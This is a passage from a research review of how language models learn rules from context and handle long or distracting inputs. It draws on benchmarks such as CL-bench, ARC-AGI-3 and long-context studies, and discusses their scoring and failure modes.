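A model that subtracts the small kiwis may be following a memorised template, but it may also have misread the sentence or guessed that the writer wanted the small ones left out. A good experiment would use pairs like the small and eaten kiwis, in both well-known problems and new ones of equal difficulty. Researchers would have to run every version many times, because a model that solves a problem nine times in ten will sometimes fail an exact copy. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) is a useful starting point. It applies seven kinds of change, at five levels, to the 100 problems that Mirzadeh and colleagues used, and examines how models fail as well as how often.

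If memorised templates are responsible, models should lose more accuracy on the well-known problems than on the new ones. When the logic changes, their wrong answers should also match the original answer, such as 190 in the problem about eaten kiwis.

Researchers could check for misreading by asking the model whether Oliver still has the five small kiwis. If it answers no, it has misunderstood the sentence. If it answers yes but still subtracts them, it has the right information but fails to use it.

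To test whether models err because they are guessing the writer's intent, researchers could give the same questions to people. If many people also answer $39 to the question about loaves and muffins, the question is at fault. Researchers could then add a sentence saying that some details may be irrelevant. If the models had been guessing what the writer wanted, this should correct their answers about the small kiwis. But the added sentence might also make a model ignore details that matter, so researchers would need to check that it still answers 185 when Oliver eats five kiwis.

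## When the prompt supplies new rules or knowledge

A model that gets an altered school problem can still rely on the arithmetic it learned in training. Other tests supply nearly everything the model needs, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a machine that doesn't exist. Researchers use the term "context learning" to mean acquiring new rules or knowledge from the context and applying them. An assistant has to do a little of this when it reads an unusual travel policy.

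### Invented laws and messy group chats

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University, introduced a test of context learning called CL-bench in February. Experts wrote 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, spending about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. To keep models from answering from memory, they invented material, altered real material (for example, by changing historical events or scientific definitions), or chose subjects too new or obscure for models to know well. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets every criterion on a list. The best of the ten models tested was GPT-5.1:

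| Kind of context | Example | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Decide a case under a fictional country's laws | 25.3% |
| Rule systems | Write code in a new programming language | 23.7% |
| Procedures | Operate a product from its manual | 23.8% |
| Data and simulations | Work out a physical law from measurements | 18.1% |

Overall, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the ten models averaged 17.2%. Without the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks, according to *ContextGuard* (2026). Its successes therefore depended almost entirely on the supplied text.

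One task used the manual for an invented drone delivery system. The user wanted drone D-998 to take hazardous goods to Sector 4 in gusty wind, and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a particular function. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, because the manual contains no such function. But the safe alternative it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and did not specify the drone or the destination. The response met two of the four criteria.

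*CL-bench Life* (2026), published by the same group in April, has 405 tasks about everyday records such as group chats, scattered notes and fitness logs. In one, the model has to follow the planning of a book club dinner through changes of date and venue and work out who is coming. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro read a Slack channel and mistook Alice for the boss because she had created the channel, although Clara made the final decisions. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks with the context and 1.7% without it. The average of ten models with the context was 13.8%. *CLBench-V* (2026) extends context learning tests to images.

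For both tests, the researchers reported how many failed answers contained each type of error. A single answer could contain several, so the figures add up to more than 100%:

| Error | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored relevant context | 55–66% | 35–45% |
| Misread or misapplied the context | 60–66% | 76–84% |
| Used the wrong format | 33–46% | 11–16% |
| Refused to answer | 0.3–3.3% | 0.8–2.5% |

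On CL-bench, the better models tended to ignore less of the context, but they misapplied it about as often as the weaker ones. Models seem to have improved more at finding the relevant passage than at using it correctly.

### Newer models

The models in the original studies are now out of date. The AllSpark Team (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Context*, published scores for several newer ones in September, and Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Answer*, tested four models on CL-bench Life in October. These are some of the results:

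| Model | Source | CL-bench | CL-bench Life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4-preview | AllSpark Team | 27.6% | 21.5% |
| Kimi K3 | AllSpark Team | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | AllSpark Team | 23.9% | 17.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | Qi and colleagues | – | 17.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | Qi and colleagues | – | 12.1% |

The improvement since the spring is small. Hy4-preview comes from Tencent, which also helped create both tests. Neither study tested GPT-6 Astra or any of Anthropic's recent models, so the scores don't show how well the strongest current models do.

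### What all-or-nothing scoring hides

CL-bench has 31,607 criteria, or 16.6 per task on average, and GPT-5.1 judges whether an answer meets each one. The strict rule has a practical justification, since a finance department may reject an expense claim that has the right amount but the wrong cost code. However, it makes a low score easy to misread. Suppose that a model meets each criterion with probability $q$, independently of the others. It then solves a task with $n$ criteria with probability $q^n$. To solve 23.7% of tasks with 16.6 criteria each, it would need

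$$q=0.237^{1/16.6}\approx 0.92$$

A model could therefore get 92% of the details right and still fail three tasks out of four.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1, at medium reasoning effort, met 76.0% of the criteria and solved 22.6% of the tasks. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 76% of them would solve only about 1% of tasks. The misses must therefore cluster, with some answers entirely right and others wrong in many places. Tasks with only a few criteria also raise the solve rate.

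Most of the failures that Zhong and colleagues report seem to involve more than one missed criterion, although the paper describes most of them as near misses. GPT-5.1 missed exactly one criterion on 281 tasks, about a fifth of those it failed. Forgiving one miss per task would raise its solve rate to about 37%. The paper's averages also imply that a typical failed answer met only about 64% of its criteria.

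The judge's mistakes also affect scores. In *CL-bench Life*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 93.2% of individual verdicts. With an average of 13.2 criteria per task, they disagreed on nearly one criterion per task. If a judge wrongly rejected just 1% of the criteria that an answer met, a perfect answer to a task with 17 criteria would fail about 16% of the time. Errors of this size can't explain why models fail most of the tasks, but they probably prevent a perfect score.

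### Rules that the question leaves out

A request rarely repeats every rule that applies to it. In one example from Zhong and colleagues, a user supplies a 40,000-token description of a computer system and asks the model to log anomalies. According to the description, the log must contain the exact phrase "Sequence_Gap_Warning" if a reserved event number is missing. A model that detects the missing number but omits the phrase fails the task.

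Zhong and colleagues classified 55.4% of CL-bench's criteria as tests of such local rules, 22.6% as tests of facts, and the rest as ambiguous. A reader could infer only 23.3% of the local rules from the question alone, but could trace 95.5% of them to the context. When the researchers asked GPT-5.1 to list the rules a correct answer would have to follow, without showing it the criteria, its lists covered 94.4% of the rules in the criteria.

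They then had GPT-5.1 write such a list before answering, check its draft against the list and repair any violations. This raised its solve rate from 22.6% to 28.1%, slightly above Hy4-preview's score without such help. A list made for a different task lowered the score below its starting point, so the particular rules mattered. None of 12 existing methods, including several that search or reorganise the context, improved the score by more than one percentage point.

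These results resemble selection failures, because the model could state rules that it had not followed. Listing the rules solved only part of the problem. GPT-5.1 still failed most tasks with the list, the check and the repair, although it met 81.1% of all criteria.

Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in everyday records. One user pasted 50 chess games and said they were uncomfortable with chess notation. Two turns later, the user asked which moves would have been better, and all four models answered in chess notation. Across the whole test, the models met 81% of the criteria whose wording largely appeared in the final request, but only 67% of the others.

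Their remedy has the model write down, before it answers, what the request requires and what it needs to look up. This and a check afterwards raised Grok 4.7's solve rate from 17.5% to 28.4%. When they tested the parts separately on GPT-6-Luna, most of the benefit came from instructions that were the same for every task, such as to include every item that qualifies and to commit to a definite answer. These instructions raised its solve rate from 12.1% to 17.0%. Adding questions about the particular request raised it to 18.8%, while checking the answer afterwards made no significant difference.

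The fixed instructions contained no information about any user's records. Some of the failures must therefore have come from general habits, such as giving a few examples when the criteria required a complete list. Better instructions or training could correct these habits without improving the model's understanding of the context.

### Games without instructions

Models have improved much faster on another set of unfamiliar problems, the ARC-AGI series. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. In the ARC Prize competition, whose winning programs can run offline, the best score on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize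 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The ARC Prize Foundation introduced the third version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of simple video games with no instructions. The player has to discover what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Unlike the octopus on the telegraph cable, the player can test a guess by acting on it. At least two people without special training solved each game.

Models did very badly at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts and found three common problems:

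- **They noticed an effect but missed the rule.** In a painting game, Opus discovered how to turn a container and how to dip it in paint, but never combined the two actions to copy the target picture. This was the most common problem.
- **They mistook the game for one they knew.** GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to destroy bricks.
- **They won without understanding why.** Opus finished the first level of one game while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects, and it never recovered from the mistake.

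In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had changed two settings in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. One keeps the model's earlier reasoning available from move to move, and the other condenses a conversation when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described both settings in July. With them, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the painting game, while no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level.

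ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for both kinds of harness. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Reasoning effort made a large difference with that harness, but very little when the model's earlier reasoning was available. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98.0% with its earlier reasoning available.

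OpenAI's comparison table listed Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. A forum commenter called intenex fairly objected that this was misleading, citing an estimate that Sol would score about 30% with the new settings. But the model also improved a great deal under both setups. The best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% with the standard harness, and from roughly 30% to 99.9% with the new settings. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it wasn't succeeding by trying every possible action.

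### Why the games may be easier

Part of the apparent contrast between the game and CL-bench results comes from comparing different models. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on the games, but the CL-bench scores are from other models. GPT-6-Luna is from the same generation as Astra, but its 12.1% on CL-bench Life doesn't show what Astra would score.

If the strongest models do have more trouble with documents than with games, the most likely reason is that games provide feedback. A player who misunderstands a game soon makes a move that has the wrong effect, and can try something else. A model that overlooks a clause in a manual gets no such signal before it submits its answer. ARC Prize also notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals. In a document task, the model has to decide which of many rules apply, and the user may not have stated all the requirements.

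Developers can also generate games and have a program check whether the model has won, which makes training examples easy to produce. Examples based on documents are harder to produce. To create them, the AllSpark Team took 3,515 public documents, such as court opinions and technical standards, and had a model change the names and numbers. Another model then answered questions about the altered documents, and the team kept only the questions that it answered much better with the document than without it. This produced 9,625 training examples.

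Training on these examples raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score on CL-bench from 13.7% to 22.8%. Further training that rewarded the model for each criterion it met raised its score to 24.6%, slightly above the 23.9% of Qwen3.8-2.4T, the much larger model that supplied the example answers. The examples covered 16 of CL-bench's 18 subject areas, so some of the improvement may be specific to the test. But the model's score also rose from 8.4% to 13.8% on CL-bench Life, whose contexts are quite different.

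Training had a mixed effect on ARC-AGI-2. The first stage raised the model's score from 6.8% to 18.6%, which suggests that documents and puzzles require some of the same skills. After the second stage, which rewarded meeting the criteria for document tasks, the score fell to 9.2%, so getting better at one kind of unfamiliar problem doesn't reliably improve performance on the other.

### Which explanation fits

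The shallow-pattern view explains why GPT-5.5 mistook another game for Breakout. It may also explain some differences within CL-bench. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on applying legal rules and regulations, while most solved under 15% of those on new mathematical systems. The legal tasks may have been easier because legal provisions follow a familiar form even when their content is invented, but the mathematics may simply be harder. GPT-6 Astra's success is harder to explain this way. Practice on similar games may have helped, but the model still had to work out the rules of each new game.

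Unreliable use of context best explains why GPT-5.1 did not follow rules that it could list. It also fits the high rate of misapplied information in both tests. The effects of the harness settings, the fixed instructions and the additional training support the third view, that tests and training explain many of the failures. But none of these changes brought any model close to solving most of the document tasks.

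A direct comparison would test the same model on the same rules with and without feedback. Researchers could write a complete manual for an ARC-AGI-3 game and ask for a full solution in one attempt, then turn one of CL-bench's invented rule systems into a simulator that reports each illegal move. If Astra did well whenever it received feedback and badly whenever it didn't, its main difficulty would be noticing its own mistakes. If it failed on the invented rules even with feedback, the rules themselves would be the problem.

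Researchers should also test rules one at a time before combining them. If a model followed the full set much less often than its accuracy on each rule alone implied, the rules would seem to interfere with each other, as the unreliable-use view predicts. If it failed to follow a few unusual rules even when each was given alone, but followed equally complicated familiar ones, that would favour the view that it relies on shallow patterns.

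Finally, experts who didn't write the tasks should answer some of them under the same all-or-nothing scoring. If these experts also missed many of the unstated requirements, the criteria would account for part of the low solve rate. If they met nearly all of them, the models' low scores would be much stronger evidence of a weakness in context learning.

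## Long inputs and irrelevant material

The correct reimbursement for the employee's dinner is the same whether the assistant receives only the travel policy or the policy plus 300 pages of unrelated company documents. With the longer input, though, the assistant has to find the relevant clause before applying it. A wrong answer could come from a failure at either step, and many tests of long inputs can't show which step failed.

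### Finding the passage

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gave models a question and a stack of passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Models did best when the passage was near the beginning or end of the stack and worse when it was in the middle.

The usual test of whether a model can find information in a long text is called "needle in a haystack". A tester hides a sentence, the needle, in a long text about other things and asks the model a question that the needle answers. In Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), for example, one question is about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the needle is that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week. The question and needle share so many words that a model can find the needle by matching them and then copy the answer.

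*NoLiMa* (2025) makes the test harder by avoiding shared words between the question and the needle. One question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Answering requires knowing that the museum is in Helsinki. According to Chroma, 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs need such outside knowledge, so a model's failure may reflect missing knowledge rather than poor search.

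Chroma's test of 18 models partly avoids this problem. For each question, the company wrote eight needles, some worded much like the question and others less so. Models did well with both kinds in short texts, but as the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the less similar needles. Moving the needle among 11 positions made no notable difference, so the weakness in the middle had disappeared, at least on this simple task. Chroma sells retrieval software and benefits if customers think long contexts are unreliable, but it has published its code so others can check the results.

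OpenAI uses a needle test in which a long conversation contains eight very similar requests, such as requests for a poem on the same subject. The model has to reproduce the reply to a specified one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of up to a million. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Finding a clearly described passage is therefore nearly solved for Astra, but the test only requires the model to copy the passage.

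### Losses when the model can find the evidence

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out failure to find the evidence as the cause of errors on long inputs. They took short problems and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between the evidence and the question. The evidence stayed in one piece at the beginning, where models should find it most easily. One task listed the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. The other tasks came from standard tests of school mathematics, exam knowledge and programming.

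In a separate run, the researchers asked each model to recite the evidence and the question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. They then weakened the distraction. First they replaced the essays with blank spaces. Next they masked the filler, so that attention could reach only the evidence and the question. In another version, they put the blank spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence was right next to the question.

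The table gives the change in percentage points at 30,000 tokens for two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. MMLU is the exam test.

| | Llama, sums | Mistral, sums | Llama, MMLU | Mistral, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recital, essays as filler | −17.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −28.9 |
| Accuracy, essays as filler | −85.0 | −66.0 | −24.2 | −20.3 |
| Accuracy, blank spaces as filler | −48.0 | −28.0 | −20.2 | −14.0 |
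| Accuracy, masked filler | −50.0 | −34.0 | −21.1 | −11.8 |
| Accuracy, blank spaces before the evidence | −20.0 | −17.0 | −19.4 | −10.1 |

The clearest case is Mistral on sums, where accuracy fell from 68% to 2% even though the model could still recite the evidence 99% of the time. "Perfect retrieval" is too strong a description of some other results, such as Mistral's on MMLU, where its ability to recite the evidence fell by more than its accuracy did. The paper's abstract reports losses of 13.9% to 85%, which leaves out a few smaller ones, such as Llama's losses on school mathematics of 5.4 points at 7,500 tokens and 12.3 at 30,000.

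The masked version is the most informative because masked tokens, unlike other extra tokens, can't draw attention away from the evidence, yet the models still lost accuracy. The only remaining difference was the greater distance between the evidence and the question. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so models also receive information about each token's position. Du and colleagues connect the losses to earlier work suggesting that models are trained too little on some positions. If so, more training on long texts might remove the weakness.

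The recitation took place in a separate run, so it shows only that a model could retrieve the evidence when told to. The model may not have retrieved it when solving the problem.

Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy when the filler was blank space. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every sum right at every length. On school mathematics at 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points and Gemini gained 6.2. The paper also reports large losses for a Claude model on MMLU, but it gives Claude identical figures for sums and programming, which looks like a copying error. The paper left commercial models out of the recital test because some occasionally refused to recite.

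### Reciting the evidence first

Du and colleagues then had the model copy out the relevant evidence before answering from a new prompt that contained only that copy and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays in the input, this method raised Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to the 70.6% it had scored without the essays. GPT-4o gained up to four points on a test that required it to pick out relevant documents. Small open models did worse on that test when they used the method, because they copied the wrong material.

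Mistral's recovery means that it could find the evidence and solve the problem, but often failed to do both in one attempt. This fits the view that models use context unreliably. It is harder to explain by reliance on shallow patterns, since the problem was equally familiar in both versions. However, the new prompt removes the essays, the distance and the length together, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the failures.

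Copying from the prompt can also contribute to errors on long inputs. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, gave seven reasoning models arithmetic problems buried in other numerical descriptions. All seven copied more of the prompt into their reasoning as the prompt got longer. The researchers measured copying as the share of ten-token sequences in the reasoning that also appeared in the prompt. For DeepSeek-V3.2 at 64,000 tokens, accuracy was 55% to 64% when this share was below 0.4, but fell to 11% and then to zero as the share rose further. Wrong answers were associated with copying everything rather than just the relevant facts. The copying may not cause the errors, since a model that is already failing may copy more as a result. But training models with a reward for copying relevant text and a penalty for copying the rest raised average scores by up to 4.6 points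 more than ordinary training did.

When the model recites the relevant text may also matter. *RecaLLM* (2026) describes a test in which models look up an entry in a large dictionary. They did much worse when they first had to solve a mathematics problem to learn which entry they needed, although they still solved the problem. The paper's remedy is to train models to pause during their reasoning and copy the relevant text exactly. Training on contexts of up to 10,000 tokens improved results on contexts of up to 128,000, which suggests that the skill carries over to longer inputs.

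### Shorter reasoning

Irrelevant text can also make a reasoning model stop too early. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put Shakespeare's plays in front of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems:

| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy, with Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
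| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |

The models whose reasoning shrank most also lost the most accuracy. The plays didn't seem to confuse them, and in the reasoning the researchers read, the model briefly called the text irrelevant and moved on. Most of the shortening came after the model found its first possible answer, when it would normally have checked its work.

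To test whether the plays caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning from Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model continue. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in the prompt, the model ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 46% of the time. Without the plays, it did so 21% of the time and wrote "wait" about twice as often.

They also had models recheck their finished reasoning, with the plays still present or removed. Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays and to 71.8% without them. Qwen3.5-27B reached 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, still well below its 74.5% on the problems alone. Deleting the irrelevant text therefore seems to help a little more than rechecking alone, though differences this small could partly be chance.

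Training can correct a model's tendency to stop reasoning early. After fine-tuning on examples with irrelevant text, a small Olmo model reasoned for almost as long with the plays in its input as without them. The plays still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before fine-tuning, so shorter reasoning was probably not the main cause of the drop.

### Distractors that resemble the answer

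Models can ignore unrelated text more easily than text that resembles the answer, such as last year's version of a travel policy. Chroma tested such distractors with a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, adding a professor's tip and the classmate's worst advice, among others. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the text. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one.

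Chroma also compared full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens with versions cut to the roughly 300 relevant tokens. Every model did much better with the short versions. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 had to work out how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. It replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although the history contained them.

An experiment by the AI company Seekr resembles the example of the folder of near-duplicate policies. In *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, Sugue (2026) reports that the company tested models on 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% correctly when it had only the right statement and 85.0% when it also had statements from other years. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 92.5% to 87.5%. These drops amount to eight and four questions, and both models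 were old by November 2026, but they had the right document throughout.

Newer models can also fail badly among near-misses. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models about 26,000 random strings of letters and asked for five in a row that were in alphabetical order. They then added eight near-misses, each with one pair of strings swapped:

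| Model, high reasoning effort | No near-misses | Scattered near-misses | Near-misses grouped around the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

The near-misses did no harm when grouped around the answer, perhaps because the group made that part of the list stand out. When they were scattered, a model had to find and reject each one while writing no more than 16,000 tokens, and running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. Extra tokens helped GPT-5.4 but didn't eliminate the gap. Scattered near-misses did much less damage in lists of words from real documents, where Opus fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. The collapse to almost zero may therefore be specific to random strings and a tight limit on reasoning.

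### How much of a text reaches the answer

Checking an answer claim by claim doesn't reveal which parts of the document it left out. CoPE, a method that Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025), in *Lost-in-the-Later*, introduced, reports the share of the answer's statements that the text supports, but it also adds a second score. This one divides the text into parts and compares the number of answer statements $S_i$ that part $q$ supports with the number of sentences in that part, $|Q_q|$:

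$$\mathrm{CR}_q=\frac{1}{|Q_q|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{Q_q\text{ supports }S_i\}$$

Suppose a policy has 40 sentences and an answer makes eight statements, six of which the policy supports. The first score is 75%. If four of the six come from the policy's first ten sentences and one comes from its last ten, the first quarter scores 40% and the last quarter scores 10%.

Tao and colleagues found that only about 50% to 76% of the content in the models' answers came from the text provided. The reasoning models o3 and Qwen3-235B had the lowest shares. All six models drew more on the beginning of the text than on the end, even when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

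The texts had at most 50 sentences, so very long inputs didn't cause this bias. The prompt only asked the model to talk about a topic using the information, and a reasonable answer can leave much of it out. When the prompt asked the model to use only the text and draw evenly on all of it, the model used the different parts much more evenly. This suggests that instructions can reduce the bias. But a model with this bias would be prone to miss an exception at the end of a policy.

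### Agents with growing contexts

An agent adds to its own context as it works, because every email or spreadsheet it opens becomes part of the input for its next step. Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, gave agents 15 office tasks and varied how much material they had to read. In one task, the agent collects exam dates from course pages and emails and enters them in a spreadsheet. The instructions stay the same, but the number of courses and messages grows. These are the shares of tasks completed:

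| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Zeng and colleagues describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw with short contexts:

- **Incomplete reasoning:** An agent collected exam dates from the course pages but ignored those in the emails.
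- **Forgotten instructions:** An agent changed the column names in a file after being told to keep them.
- **Too little exploration:** An agent looked at the first 100 products in a shop, found none that met the criteria and stopped, although the shop had more than 200.
- **Altered facts:** An agent read a machine's vibration level correctly as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

The vibration error is a clear case of a model finding a fact and then failing to use it. The overall decline, however, has causes besides length. Tasks with more courses have more exams to enter, and one mistake fails the whole task. Claude's context window held only 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek's 130,000, so the software had to delete their earliest material in the largest tasks.

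The most reliable remedy was to let the agent write a program that called the tools and returned only the result. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek's from 10.7% to 24.0%. Like reciting the evidence into a new prompt, this method keeps irrelevant material out of the context. A program can also go through every page of a product list without stopping early, so the shorter context may not be the only reason it helped.

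### Length in the newest tests

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Du and colleagues' full set of controls on a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra. The nearest evidence from late 2026 is Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*. They gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. For each question, they measured how widely the evidence was scattered:

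$$\text{dispersion}=\frac{\text{other text between the first and last pieces of evidence}}{\text{all other text}}$$

A 100,000-token file with two short pieces of evidence 50,000 tokens apart has a dispersion of about 0.5. If all the evidence is in one paragraph, the dispersion is zero.

Increasing text length from the 25th to the 75th percentile for the same kind of task lowered the predicted score by 1.13 points when dispersion was low and by 2.01 when it was high. The abstract says performance degrades "sharply" when evidence is scattered, which seems too strong for a loss of two points. The small effect is encouraging, but every text had at least 32,000 tokens, and much of the loss in Du and colleagues' experiment had already occurred by about 7,000.

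Another test from October 2026 found a larger effect in much shorter prompts. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026), four models answered 99.1% of the simplest logic questions correctly when the typical prompt had 133 tokens, and 85.5% when it had about 2,600. The longer prompts may also have contained more distracting material, so length did not necessarily cause the drop.

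### What would show that length no longer matters

A convincing test would give the strongest models the same problems with the same evidence and change only the amount of unrelated text, from none to a million tokens. The problems should be hard enough that the models sometimes fail the short version, because a perfect score at every length, like GPT-4o's on the sums, could hide a small loss of ability. The models would also need enough tokens for reasoning that they don't fail just by running out.

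Researchers would then have to show that any loss of accuracy on longer inputs is very small, which takes more data than failing to find a loss. If a model scores 90% at each of two lengths, on a different set of 1,000 problems each time, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points, $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single score. To narrow the 95% margin of error to one point either way, researchers would need about 7,000 problems at each length, or fewer if they used the same problems at both. Du and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and their programming test has 164 problems.

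If accuracy held steady whether researchers lengthened the input with essays, blank spaces or masked text, length by itself would no longer be lowering accuracy for those models and tasks. If accuracy held steady with unrelated text but fell when researchers added related but irrelevant text, such as last year's policy, the remaining cause would be distraction. If accuracy fell only when the model's reasoning got shorter, and recovered when the model had to keep checking, the cause would be the model's tendency to stop reasoning early.

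## Combining several sources of information

Suppose the travel policy sets the dinner limit by grade, and the employee can claim €30 instead of €50 because her contract puts her in grade three. A colleague has also written in the email thread that everyone can claim €50. To answer €30, the assistant has to find the grade-three limit in the policy and the employee's grade in her contract, combine them, and give the colleague's message little weight. A failure at any of these steps could produce the same wrong answer, €50.

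### Joining two facts

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) noticed that models often knew two facts but could not answer a question that joined them. They named this the compositionality gap. Let $N_{\text{both}}$ be the number of questions for which a model knows both facts when asked about each separately, and $N_{\text{joined}}$ the number of those for which it also answers the combined question correctly. The gap is

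$$G=1-\frac{N_{\text{joined}}}{N_{\text{both}}}$$

Suppose a model can name the directors of 80 films and, when asked separately, give each director's birth year. If it gets only 48 right when a single question asks for the birth year of a film's director, the gap is 40%. Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the count includes only questions for which the model can supply both facts.

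Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured the gap in newer models on four tasks, such as naming the capital of the country that contains a given park. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest. It was 49% in GPT-4o and 18% in o4-mini, a reasoning model that could write up to 2,000 tokens of steps before answering.

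They also looked for the middle fact inside a small Llama model, using a method that converts the activity in each layer into the words it most favours. When the model had to give the Spanish opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. The model may have learned to go straight from film to year, or it may have held the name in a form the method can't read. The appearance of the middle fact was only weakly related to accuracy. Claude used a two-step route and a shortcut at once to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, which also suggests that models can use both.

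A model can sometimes skip the intermediate step in a question if its training text mentions the first and last items together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, excludes questions where this might have happened. One of its example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter test that fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Models therefore cannot always reason with the facts they can recall.

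In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), three small models knew nearly every fact in 20 two-step chains but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. Their wrong answers were typically the middle fact, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model that answers "Denmark" has probably completed the first step but not the second. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises earlier studies which found that the network contained the middle fact but its later layers often did not use it. Both findings are consistent with the view that models use information unreliably.

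### What models can do without writing steps

Models have become much better at joining facts in a single step. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to reply immediately, and guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

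| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

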